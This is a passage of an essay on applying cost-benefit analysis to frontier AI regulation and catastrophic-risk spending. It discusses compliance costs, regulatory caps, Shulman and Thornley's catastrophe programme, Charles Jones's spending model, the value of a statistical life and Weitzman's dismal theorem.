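Kenkel tells a story about the economist Alfred Kahn, who chaired the board that regulated American airlines and wanted to lift its controls. When someone asked how the airlines would innovate, Kahn replied that if he knew, he could order the innovations. After deregulation, airlines lowered fares, added flights and reorganized their networks, gains that an analysis of the old controls could hardly have listed in advance.

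Such losses also recur every year a rule stays in force. If a waiting period delays the public release of every new model by three months, users are always three months behind.

Agencies may miss much of a rule's cost even when they try to estimate it. The Council of Economic Advisers relies on work by Casey Mulligan, a University of Chicago economist, who re-estimated the costs of rules from 2016. At four agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission, he put the true costs at 17 times the reported ones, because the agencies typically counted little beyond paperwork. If that held for an AI reporting rule, an official estimate of $10 million would leave out $160 million. But Mulligan's figure is an average over very different rules, so it is a reason to suspect an underestimate but a poor guide to its size for any one rule.

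People who make this argument face the same measurement problem, because a medicine that nobody develops is as hard to measure as an attack that never happens. Kenkel would have agencies ask industry experts to predict what research a rule would discourage, and the International Center for Law & Economics wants formal assessments of each AI rule's effect on innovation. If expert judgment is good enough for estimating lost innovation, an agency can fairly use expert judgment of the same quality to estimate the chance of disaster.

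### Large firms and new entrants

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs most on small firms. The Council of Economic Advisers cites a study that put the cost of federal regulation in 2012 at over $15,000 per employee in firms with fewer than 50 staff, and nearly $12,000 in firms with 100 or more. It also cites evidence that a 10% increase in federal restrictions on an industry is associated with a 0.47% fall in the number of new firms. According to Kenkel, when the FDA extended tobacco regulation to e-cigarettes, it expected at least half the existing makers of the liquids to leave the market, because each application would cost between $182,000 and $2 million.

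Broughel expects licensing AI models to reduce competition, especially from developers who publish their models for anyone to use. Dudley points out that the 2003 circular sets a particularly demanding burden of proof for controls on entry, except where they are indispensable to health and safety. Supporters of a licence for frontier AI would have to show that it qualifies for this exception.

How far this applies to a frontier AI rule depends on which companies it covers. Most start-ups will never train a model that counts as frontier, and the companies that do are among the richest in the world. A size threshold exempts newcomers at first, although the Cato Institute argues that rules based on a model's size or computing power favor large companies over them. But an article in Lawfare warns that many more models than legislators intended have passed or will soon pass the thresholds in recent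 state bills. If nobody updates a threshold, a rule meant for five companies could end up covering hundreds.

Companies of any size suffer when officials restrict models without published standards. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026) describes the White House's use of export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in the summer of 2026. Anthropic shut the models down for weeks, and outsiders never learned what made them too dangerous or what would have made them safe enough. Londoño, who writes for Cato, dislikes formal licensing but thinks the export controls were worse, because a licensing agency acting under a statute would have to give public reasons that companies could contest. A compulsory cost-benefit analysis would put some of the same pressure on officials to justify their decisions.

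### Risks that a rule creates

Rules that delay a technology can cause deaths as well as financial losses. Broughel recommends risk-risk analysis, which means comparing the dangers a rule reduces with those it increases. His example is golden rice, which scientists engineered to supply beta-carotene to people whose diets lack vitamin A. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years, and he blames the delay for countless deaths in poor countries. Winter and Bullock, who support AI regulation, grant a similar point about nuclear power. Excessive nuclear rules arguably led to many deaths, because people kept breathing pollution that more nuclear plants would have prevented.

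The Cato Institute warns that holding AI back could slow health tools, self-driving cars and automated defences against cyberattacks. Broughel adds that a pause would stop well-intentioned developers while hostile states and criminal groups carried on.

Suppose a three-month waiting period prevents 50 expected deaths a year from misuse but delays a diagnostic tool that would save 400 people a year. Each delay then results in 100 deaths that the tool would have prevented. If developers release one such model a year, the rule leads to 50 more deaths a year than it prevents. An agency that compared alternatives might find a better version, such as one that lets hospitals and security teams use the model during the wait. The effect of a real waiting period would depend on how much attackers and defenders each gain from early access, which an agency would have to find out.

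Broughel goes further and argues that society should by default rely on resilience (growing richer and adapting) rather than prevention. He lists eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks). Resilience is clearly better in four of them and prevention in none. But in those four, the technology is impossible or harmless, or policy cannot achieve the desired outcome, so the result follows from the assumptions. He leaves the choice open even where the risk is existential and a solution is cheap, which is the situation many supporters of safety rules believe they are in.

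### Why cap total costs as well

A regulatory budget, such as the ten-for-one rule now in force, adds a limit on the total cost of rules. One argument for it is that agencies, as Dudley observes, have an incentive to find extra benefits for the option they prefer and to play down extra costs. They also tend to study one rule at a time, while companies have to comply with all of them. Kenkel quotes Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama and recalled that cumulative burdens may have been the most common complaint he heard in government.

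The combined burden of several rules can exceed the sum of their separate burdens. When a government doubles a tax, the economic loss from it roughly quadruples, because each increase deters more valuable transactions than the last. Kenkel argues that regulation works in a similar way. Suppose an industry's yearly loss is $1 million times the square of the number of rules. The first rule causes a loss of $1 million. The eleventh raises the total from $100 million to $121 million, but an agency that studied it in isolation would record a loss of $1 million instead of $21 million. Under a cap, the agency has to remove an old rule, which would save the industry $21 million. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that agencies responded to the two-for-one rule of President Trump's first term by eliminating 5.5 regulations for each significant new one.

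This is a good argument for counting cumulative costs, but it isn't a reason for a cap to ignore benefits. The Council of Economic Advisers counts only costs in its own report, saying that economists disagree about how to estimate benefits. It calculates that repealing all the Biden administration's rules could raise annual growth by 0.29 percentage points. That calculation assumes the rules had no market benefits, which the Council admits in a footnote is "certainly violated in practice".

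A cap also changes which rule an agency should choose. In the truck example, an agency with little room under its cap should prefer the cheap mirror to the sensor, because the mirror brings more benefit per dollar. For the same reason, an agency under a cap would favor inexpensive AI rules, such as incident reporting, over a waiting period, even if the waiting period had larger net benefits.

### Disasters that have not happened yet

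Critics say that a test that counts only measurable effects is biased against rules meant to prevent unprecedented disasters. An agency can look up what developers pay their compliance staff, but nobody has data on the damage from an AI disaster that has never occurred. If unmeasured benefits count as zero, a rule that costs $300 million a year has a net cost of $300 million a year, however great the danger. The same rule might pass easily the year after a disaster, when the agency would have its data, but by then it could only prevent a repeat.

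Defenders of the 2003 guidance reply that it doesn't treat unmeasured benefits as zero. Dudley quotes Executive Order 12866, which requires agencies to include effects that are "difficult to quantify but are nevertheless essential to consider". Agencies may describe such effects, judge how important they are, and use a break-even analysis. The $300 million rule would break even if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 3 in 10,000. The agency can't prove that the rule would do so, but it can describe the attack it fears and the safeguard the rule would add, and explain why it thinks a cut of that size is plausible. Critics can then dispute those specific claims.

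This reply is a correct reading of the circular, but not everyone in this camp can use it. Kenkel wants agencies to describe unpriced effects and leave the weighing to elected officials and the public, so an agency with a strong unpriced case for a rule could not act on its own judgment. The critics' objection also applies fully to the regulatory budget, because the budget does not count benefits. An administration that applies both tests can correctly say that its guidance allows for unmeasured benefits and still block the rule on cost alone.

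### Rules that could pass, and evidence that would count

Several of these writers describe AI rules they could accept. Londoño wants Congress to create a regime with clear criteria that apply only to significant risks, public reasons and a chance to appeal. Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, would aim new governance at clear market failures or at legal uncertainty that holds up important development. Broughel prefers disclosure to detailed design requirements and registration to licensing. Howell (2026), in the AEI article *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models.

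Proponents also want rules to end or change when they don't work. In its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* on the 2023 draft circular, the Competitive Enterprise Institute argues that private investors usually abandon a project that loses money, while most federal rules are all but irreversible. Broughel suggests sunset clauses, under which a licensing regime would expire without strong evidence of success, and Dudley wants agencies to plan how they will evaluate a rule when they write it.

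A rule that met these conditions might require ten developers to tell the government within three days if tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. If it cost each developer $2 million a year, preventing two deaths a year would cover its cost. Congress could let it expire after four years unless the agency showed that officials had acted on the reports. The reports would also give the agency better evidence about the size of the risk, which the case for stricter rules most lacks.

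Supporters disagree about who should write such a rule. Dudley would let states try different approaches and learn from the results. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, wants one federal statute that overrides state laws, arguing that a patchwork is costly and confusing. State experiments are poorly suited to frontier AI because developers sell the same model everywhere and may follow the strictest state's rule in all fifty.

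Among supporters of this requirement, Broughel explains most clearly what would change their minds. He thinks the most stringent oversight can make sense when a risk is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and he would accept legal restrictions on software that was likely to make methods of producing dangerous pathogens easily accessible. Researchers could test for this by giving one group of novices the model and another only the internet, then comparing how far each gets with a harmless substitute. A documented attack would also count, as would evidence that a similar rule had reduced incidents in another country. Broughel's preference for waiting depends heavily on his presumption that early signs of trouble would precede an AI catastrophe. Waiting would be a poor plan if the first clear sign could be the catastrophe itself.

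Peter Salib is a law professor who is sceptical of AI regulation in general. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025), he is puzzled by writers who agree that catastrophic AI risks call for targeted rules but oppose the actual bills. Those bills may have had real faults, but people who ask for evidence should be able to say what evidence would be enough. They could answer Salib by stating, before the next bill is proposed, what trial result or how many incidents would persuade them to support it.

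## The case that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports large spending on AI safety

Some supporters of heavy spending on AI safety think ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports it, although people who want safety measures to show measured net benefits usually expect most of them to fail. The supporters' argument uses the value of a statistical life, counts only people who are alive now, and doesn't assume that a disaster is likely.

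About 330 million people live in the United States. A programme that cuts the chance of them all dying by 0.1 percentage points saves 330,000 lives on average. At $10 million per statistical life, that is worth $3.3 trillion, roughly a tenth of what the country produces in a year. The government could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a programme and the benefits would still exceed the cost.

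### The programme that Shulman and Thornley cost

Shulman and Thornley make the argument most carefully in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Most of their probabilities come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of disaster over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Other experts' estimates for AI vary widely.

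The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, so the chance of at least one is 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so if a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion, each American's chance of dying in it is at least 5 in 9. After allowing for people who would die of something else first, Shulman and Thornley estimate that the average American has a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

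Their programme would run for a decade and include about $176 billion for vaccines, protective equipment and other biodefence, and $122 billion for a network that would check waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Measures against nuclear war would cost up to $10 billion, and AI safety research and governance up to another $10 billion. The total is about $320 billion, but they assume $400 billion to be safe. They expect the programme to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage point, and they put a conservative value on that reduction.

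| Step | Value of the benefit |
|---|---|
| Every American's risk falls by 0.1 point, at $10 million per statistical life | $3.3 trillion |
| Use $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's 2021 range | $2.3 trillion |
| Assume that a catastrophe kills only 5 in 9 Americans | $1.27 trillion |
| Discount at 7%, as if the whole benefit came after ten years | $646 billion |
| Count only Americans alive today | $517 billion |

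The programme's benefits exceed its costs at every step, even if all the costs are paid at the start. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk is more likely. With that cut, a 3% discount rate and the department's main 2021 value of a statistical life, $11.8 million, the benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

The cut in risk is the weakest of these numbers. To defend it, they ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar. That is about a twentieth of the risk they estimate, which seems modest if their estimate is roughly right. On their cautious assumptions the programme breaks even at a cut of 1 in 1,600, and with the higher value of life and the 3% rate, at 1 in 4,000. The programme can't remove more risk than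 there is, so someone who thinks the whole risk for the decade is smaller than 1 in 4,000 should reject it as a defence against global catastrophe.

The biodefence part has firmer support, because pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, while AI has no comparable record. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than this part of the programme costs. The AI part also takes only about 3% of the money, so we can conclude little about AI in particular from the whole package passing. But even a small reduction in risk could justify the AI spending. Using the cautious $646 billion figure, $10 billion of it would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

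### How Jones gets from the value of life to a share of GDP

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. He had earlier studied how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Here he assumes that somebody will develop AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

Imagine one person who stands for the whole population. She has an income *y*, spends *x* on AI safety and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If she survives, she enjoys the rest of her life, which has a present value of *V*. She chooses *x* to get the largest possible total of

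*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × *V*,

where *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction she gets from consuming *c*.

One more dollar for safety costs her *u*′(*c*), the satisfaction she would have had from spending it on herself. In return it lowers her chance of death by −δ′(*x*), which is worth that amount times *V*. She should keep adding dollars until the cost and the gain are equal:

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × *V*.

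If we multiply both sides by *x*, divide both by *u*′(*c*) × *c*, and then multiply and divide the right side by δ(*x*), we get

*x*/*c* = [−δ′(*x*) × *x*/δ(*x*)] × δ(*x*) × [*V*/(*u*′(*c*) × *c*)].

The left side is the ratio of safety spending to consumption. The first bracket on the right is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending. The next two terms are the risk and the value of her remaining life relative to a year's consumption.

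Jones then puts in numbers he considers low. He assumes that the risk is 1% over two decades and that 1% more spending lowers it by at least 0.01%, to 0.9999% or lower. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

The effect of spending isn't constant, since the first billion should reduce risk by more than the hundredth. In his full calculation, Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

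| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 |

More effective spending can lower the best amount, because a smaller sum then does most of the job.

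Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the assumptions at random, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and the share of it that spending could remove anywhere from none to all. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, optimal spending also falls to zero if the risk is cut to 0.1% or if spending is only a fifth as effective. Either change alone is enough.

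### Why the yearly figures look too high

Jones's yearly figures don't fit his own estimate of what people would pay. At $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk only from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000.

The cause seems to be that the model subtracts one year of lost consumption from the person's welfare, although the spending lasts ten. If we subtract all ten years and keep everything else the same, the best level of spending at the baseline is zero. Spending a year's GDP would cost about $85,000 per person and reduce risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. The first dollars would have to reduce risk about two and a half times as much to justify any spending. A rough calculation suggests that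 the best level of spending would also be zero in most of the simulated cases.

The back-of-envelope calculation is more defensible if we read its result as a total. It compares the value of life with one year's consumption, so 1.8% means spending about $1,000 per person once, or $330 billion for the country. Spread over ten years, that is $33 billion a year, which is close to the cost of the programme that Shulman and Thornley propose, though theirs covers three dangers.

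Even this smaller sum is far more than anyone spends. According to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column from 2025, the software engineer Stephen McAleese put global spending on reducing existential risk from AI at a little over $100 million in 2024. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right figure was "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In his more cautious slides from August 2025, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion a year. Over ten years that would cost each person about $3,000, so it would have to cut a 1% risk by 0.03 percentage points to break even. Spending 1% of GDP would have to cut the risk by almost 0.09 points.

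Neither target sounds impossible, but they imply very different returns. Shulman and Thornley assume that spending about $1,200 per person cuts each American's risk by 0.055 percentage points. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP, about 70 times as much, cuts it by 0.25 points. Shulman and Thornley's programme therefore reduces risk about fifteen times as much per dollar. Part of the gap is reasonable, since the first money spent should fund the best projects. The rest is guesswork, because nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Anyone who accepts the method and a risk near 1% still has to decide which return is closer to the truth.

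### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones took the idea for his model from the Covid-19 pandemic. By his figures, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade or two, so giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce the risk might be worthwhile.

He warns against relying too heavily on this comparison with the pandemic. The pandemic was short, and giving up 4% of GDP for a year or so is much easier than giving it up for ten. Few people would say that 4% was the ideal amount. The 0.3% also counts deaths that happened despite the sacrifice, so the comparison doesn't show how many deaths the 4% prevented.

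A proper comparison needs an estimate of what avoiding the COVID-19 deaths was worth. In *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) multiply the death rate by the value of a year of life and the years each victim loses. With an early mortality estimate of 0.81%, a year of life worth six years' consumption and 14.5 years lost per victim, avoiding the deaths is worth 70.5% of one year's consumption. That is too high, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. Allowing for this gives 41%, or 28% if the mortality rate is 0.44%.

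Covid-19 mostly killed old people, while an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would take about 40 years of life from the average victim, so the comparison understates the danger in this respect. The comparison gives weaker support for the claim that spending would reduce the danger. In 2020 people could see the disease spreading and knew that staying apart slowed it. Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI, and both the size of the danger and the effect of the spending are disputed.

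### Can a price for small risks be applied to everyone's death?

Agencies base the value of a statistical life on risks of around 1 in 10,000. A 1% risk is a hundred times larger, and the implied payment to avoid it, $100,000, is more than a year's GDP per person, so people may not be willing to pay that much.

In *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19* (2020), the economist James Hammitt tested whether the value people place on small reductions in risk also applies to larger ones. He considers someone with $60,000 who values small reductions at $10 million per statistical life. As she pays for larger reductions, she becomes poorer and values safety less. The table shows her average payment per statistical life, depending on how fast that value falls.

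| Risk removed | Value falls in proportion to wealth | Falls three times as fast | Falls ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $9.9 million | $9.8 million | $9.2 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9.2 million | $8.0 million | $5.8 million |
| 1 in 100 | $4.9 million | $3.1 million | $1.6 million |

The middle column is at the high end of the evidence, and the last column is far beyond it. In the first column, she would give up more than $48,000 of her $60,000 to remove a 1 in 100 risk. Hammitt finds that implausible. People may refuse to spend more than a fixed part of their budget on safety. But he allows that the model may be right, since money is of little use to someone who has died. In one survey he cites, most people valued an improvement in their chance of surviving an illness more than an equal improvement in their chance of avoiding bankruptcy.

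The objection is serious for a programme meant to eliminate a 1% risk, but it barely affects Shulman and Thornley's, which lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800. For a reduction that small, the price in the first two columns has hardly begun to fall, and their $7 million is below the price in both. Their programme also costs only about $1,200 a person.

People would also give up more in total if they could spread the payments over time. If avoiding a 1% risk is worth 1.8 years of consumption when every dollar hurts equally, then under Hall and colleagues' adjustment for falling consumption, someone who must pay within a single year would give up about 64% of that year's consumption. If she could pay over ten years, she would give up about 15% a year, more than twice as much in total.

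A further problem is that, at $10 million each, 330 million American lives are worth $3.3 quadrillion, which is more than a century of American GDP and more than anyone could pay. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) describes the value of a statistical life as a local measure that need not add up consistently across a population. The paper still uses it for pandemics, because even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. The same reasoning applies to a 0.1-percentage-point cut in extinction risk, which is worth $3.3 trillion. It doesn't apply to a policy that claims to save the whole country from near-certain death, though we would hardly need the calculation to justify such a policy.

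They also show that simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down when there are several large catastrophes to prevent, because the same income has to pay for preventing all of them. By their estimate, society would give up more than 10% of consumption every year to avert major pandemics. Separate estimates like this for AI, nuclear war and climate change could add up to more than people would agree to pay in total. Shulman and Thornley partly avoid this problem by estimating the cost of a single programme that addresses three dangers.

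The standard value of a statistical life might also be too low for catastrophic risks. Hammitt notes that people tend to pay more to avoid risks that are catastrophic, unfamiliar or frightening, and his model also includes the comfort of leaving money to one's family. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life largely from the wages of workers who accept dangerous jobs. These workers usually expect their children to outlive them, and would presumably ask for much more if the same accident would kill their children too. The estimate therefore probably leaves out part of the loss from everyone dying together. There is a separate dispute over whether an average is the right guide when the distribution has a fat tail.

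### From public spending to a particular rule

Both works make a case for spending money rather than for regulating frontier AI. Neither calculation includes a rule's compliance costs or forgone benefits, although Shulman and Thornley accept that very cautious regulation could deprive people of new products and cures. On AI, they want to fund research on how to make systems do what people intend, how those systems work inside, and which policies and institutions should govern them. An agency couldn't cite the value of that research as the benefit of an audit requirement.

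The scale of the danger also doesn't show that any particular measure works. A 1% risk could justify a great deal of spending in principle even if none of the proposed rules reduced it. DT Next observes that Jones doesn't suggest how society might spend so much money. An agency would have to compare specific options, as it did with the mirror, the sensor and the automatic brakes, and show what each one adds.

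Supporters can answer that a cut in risk is worth the same however the government achieves it, so an agency can use the price from these calculations in a break-even analysis. If a three-month wait before each release costs users $10 billion a year, the rule costs $100 billion over ten years. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, it would have to cut the decade's chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 6,500 to break even. That should be easy to accept for someone who puts the risk at 10% per century, if the wait really produces safer models. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million can reject the rule without arguing about the value of life.

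Rules may also address problems that funding safety research can't, such as the pressure on AI labs to race one another. In the interview with Gilson, Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, to fund safety research, and international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. The tax would make racing more expensive as well as pay for research, but it would also make ordinary uses of AI more expensive.

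Two rules that require the same amount of safety work can have very different costs. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who makes a lab move computing power into safety research, either from serving customers or from research into stronger models. Slowing the research gives safety work more time to catch up, but it delays both better models and the point at which the research chips can serve customers. In his baseline, taking computing power from customers costs less if they would get more than about 63.5% of the computing power once the lab stops developing stronger models. Below that share, some should come from research as well.

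In the model, customers who give up about two months' worth of services cut the chance of catastrophe to 51% if it is 75% at full speed, and to 14% if it is 25%. Gan presents these as results of a scenario built on judgments about risk, so an agency can't use them to predict what a real rule would achieve. To do that, it would have to estimate which activity shrinks, how long the delay lasts and how fast safety research produces results. Gan also points out that safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models stronger, and a regulator would need to separate them before it could enforce a minimum share for safety.

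### Why they leave out future generations

Longtermists, who give great weight to the long-run future, often treat the loss of all future generations as the main reason to prevent human extinction. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermists but advise them to keep this argument out of government policy.

Many people don't accept that failing to create future people is a great loss. The argument also supports policies that would get a government voted out. If trillions of future lives are at stake, a government should accept enormous sacrifices today for a tiny cut in the risk. It might pay researchers to stop working on mildly dangerous technologies, build sealed colonies to restart civilization, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures.

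Counting only the living also limits how much spending a tiny probability can justify, which partly answers the complaint about Pascal's mugging. At $10 million per life, a rule that cuts the chance of losing every living American by 1 in a million is worth at most $3.3 billion. Adding a thousand times as many future people at the same value would raise that to $3.3 trillion, and an official could then justify almost anything. Even when counting only the living, the official still has to show that the probability is right.

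How much future generations add to optimal spending depends on how an analyst counts them. Jones adds one generation the size of today's population and values each of its members at twice the remaining life of an average living American. This raises his optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP a year, and the average across simulations from 8.1% to 18.4%. If we count the cost of all ten years of spending, adding this generation raises the baseline answer from zero to about 5%. With that change, his baseline assumptions justify spending only if future generations count, contrary to his conclusion.

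Counting future generations at ordinary discount rates would add less. If 3.6 million Americans are born every year and an analyst values each of those lives at $10 million from the date of birth, all future births together are worth about 55% as much as today's population at a 2% discount rate, 36% at 3% and 16% at 7%. The shares would be larger if the value of life rose with income. An agency that included future generations in this way would raise its estimate, but future births wouldn't dominate it. The agency would still have to defend treating a birth that never happens like a death, and willingness to pay can't settle that, since people who don't exist have none.

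Shulman and Thornley would give weight to future generations through the preferences of people alive now. Many people are willing to pay for moral causes that bring them no direct benefit, and a cost-benefit analysis can count that willingness. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year to improve humanity's long-run prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors might rebuild after a disaster. In their view, longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but should otherwise respect the amount people choose.

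They argue that this compromise gives up little safety, because most of the measures that best protect humanity's future already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and further measures reduce risk less once those are in place. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people, and a 10% chance of ending civilization if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of spread, and early detection would halve the chance that spread ends civilization. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point. This reasoning is convincing for cheap measures such as research grants and pathogen monitoring. It is less convincing for a long pause in AI development, which would cost far more and which some people believe would reduce the danger more than any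 cheaper measure.

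## The case that averages mislead when the worst outcomes dominate

Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, values safety using an average, multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the harm it would do. An average is a good guide when ordinary outcomes make up most of it, but when a few extreme outcomes do, it depends on the chances of events that nobody has seen. Some economists and legal scholars think that in such cases agencies need another method, or should at least trust the numbers less.

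### How rare events can make up most of an average

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a type of disaster has a 1% chance each year of killing at least 10,000 people. The chance of reaching any higher toll falls in inverse proportion to the toll, so there is a 0.1% chance of at least 100,000 deaths and a 0.01% chance of at least a million. The highest possible toll is 8 billion, or roughly everyone.

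| Deaths in the event | Chance in a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 110 | 230 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 1 in 1,100 | 230 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 1 in 11,000 | 230 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 1 in 110,000 | 230 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 1 in 1.1 million | 230 |
| 1 billion to 8 billion | 1 in 11 million | 210 |
| Everyone | 1 in 80 million | 100 |

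Expected deaths are about 1,460 a year. Each tenfold rise in the toll makes an event ten times rarer, so the rare events add as much to the average as the common ones. If an agency leaves out events above a million deaths because they seem too speculative, the figure drops by about two thirds, to about 460.

This could decide whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion a year and cut all these chances by a tenth. At $14.2 million per death avoided, its benefits are worth $2.1 billion a year if the agency counts every event, but only $650 million if it stops at a million deaths.

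People would probably not discover the mistake from experience. They would see about one such event in a century, and half of these events kill fewer than 20,000 people. A century with one event that kills 20,000 people averages 200 deaths a year, about a seventh of the true average.

The result also depends on how quickly the chances fall as the death toll rises. If doubling the toll cut the chance to a quarter instead of a half, expected deaths would be 200 a year, and events above a million deaths would account for only two of those 200. An agency could estimate this rate from smaller events, but it would have to assume that the same pattern holds for much larger ones.

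Fat tails are common in practice. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, gives pandemics, earthquakes, wars and share prices as examples. The largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 index between 1871 and 2021 was about 50%, while the expected record under a bell curve with the same average and spread would be around 16%. AI has too short a history of serious harm for anyone to say whether its harms have a fat or thin tail. Phillips-Robins also notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero, which is harmless if the tail is thin but a large error if it is fat.

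### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In the example above, the loss can't be worse than everyone's death, so the average is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that without such a limit the expected loss can be infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. He listed runaway computer systems among the disasters besides climate change that might deserve the same treatment.

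His argument uses the same kind of model as OMB's 2023 guidance on risk aversion. An extra dollar is worth *C*<sup>−η</sup>, where *C* is consumption as a share of today's level and η, like OMB's ε, measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much when consumption halves, 100 times as much when it falls to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to a hundredth. The value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

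Weitzman then considers how much consumption might change over the next two centuries. If the growth rate follows a bell curve and we know how wide the curve is, very large falls are so improbable that the average value of an extra future dollar is finite. But we have to estimate the width from limited evidence, and the true curve may be wider than we think. When we average over all the widths that fit the evidence, we get a curve with a fat tail. More evidence makes this tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as the tail of a bell curve whose width we know.

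The average then becomes infinite because, for deep enough falls in consumption, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability of the fall shrinks. Suppose the chance that consumption halves *z* times is proportional to 1/*z*<sup>10</sup>. The power of 10 is invented, and more evidence would make it higher. Two halvings are 1,024 times less likely than one and make an extra dollar four times as valuable, so they add much less to the average. Eleven halvings are only 2.6 times less likely than ten, but still make an extra dollar four times as valuable, so they add more. After the seventh halving, each further one adds more than the last, and the total grows forever. With a power of 100, the same happens after about the seventy-second halving.

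If the expected loss is infinite, even a slight reduction in the danger is worth nearly all of society's income. Weitzman didn't recommend spending that much. To get a finite answer, he set a minimum level of consumption below which people die, choosing it to match the value society puts on its own survival. He suggested that this value might be at least 100 times yearly consumption per person, roughly the value of a statistical life, and perhaps far more.

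The answer is very sensitive to the value placed on survival. Weitzman considers a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, with η at 2. If survival is worth 1,000 times consumption, people would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid that risk. If it is worth 100 times consumption, the figure is 33%. Under the theorem, the expected loss grows without limit as the value of survival rises, however much evidence we have. Assuming a finite value easily removes the infinity, but the result then depends on a number that nobody knows.

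Weitzman wanted analysts to include extreme outcomes, even ones as bad as a 99% fall in consumption. He thought research on the worst outcomes would be more useful than better estimates of the likely ones. He also wanted analysts to ask how much a policy reduces the chance of extreme outcomes, and at what cost. An agency that followed this advice would spend less time refining its estimate of AI-assisted fraud and more time studying whether a rule makes the worst outcomes less likely.

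### The replies of Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argues that the theorem holds only under extreme assumptions. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction *c* of today's level is proportional to *c*<sup>*k*</sup>. The expected loss is then infinite only if η is at least *k* + 1. Nordhaus estimates that *k* is between 2.3 and 4.5, using records of large economic declines, mostly from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. If *k* is 3, η would have to be 4 or more, which he considers higher than people's normal aversion to risk.

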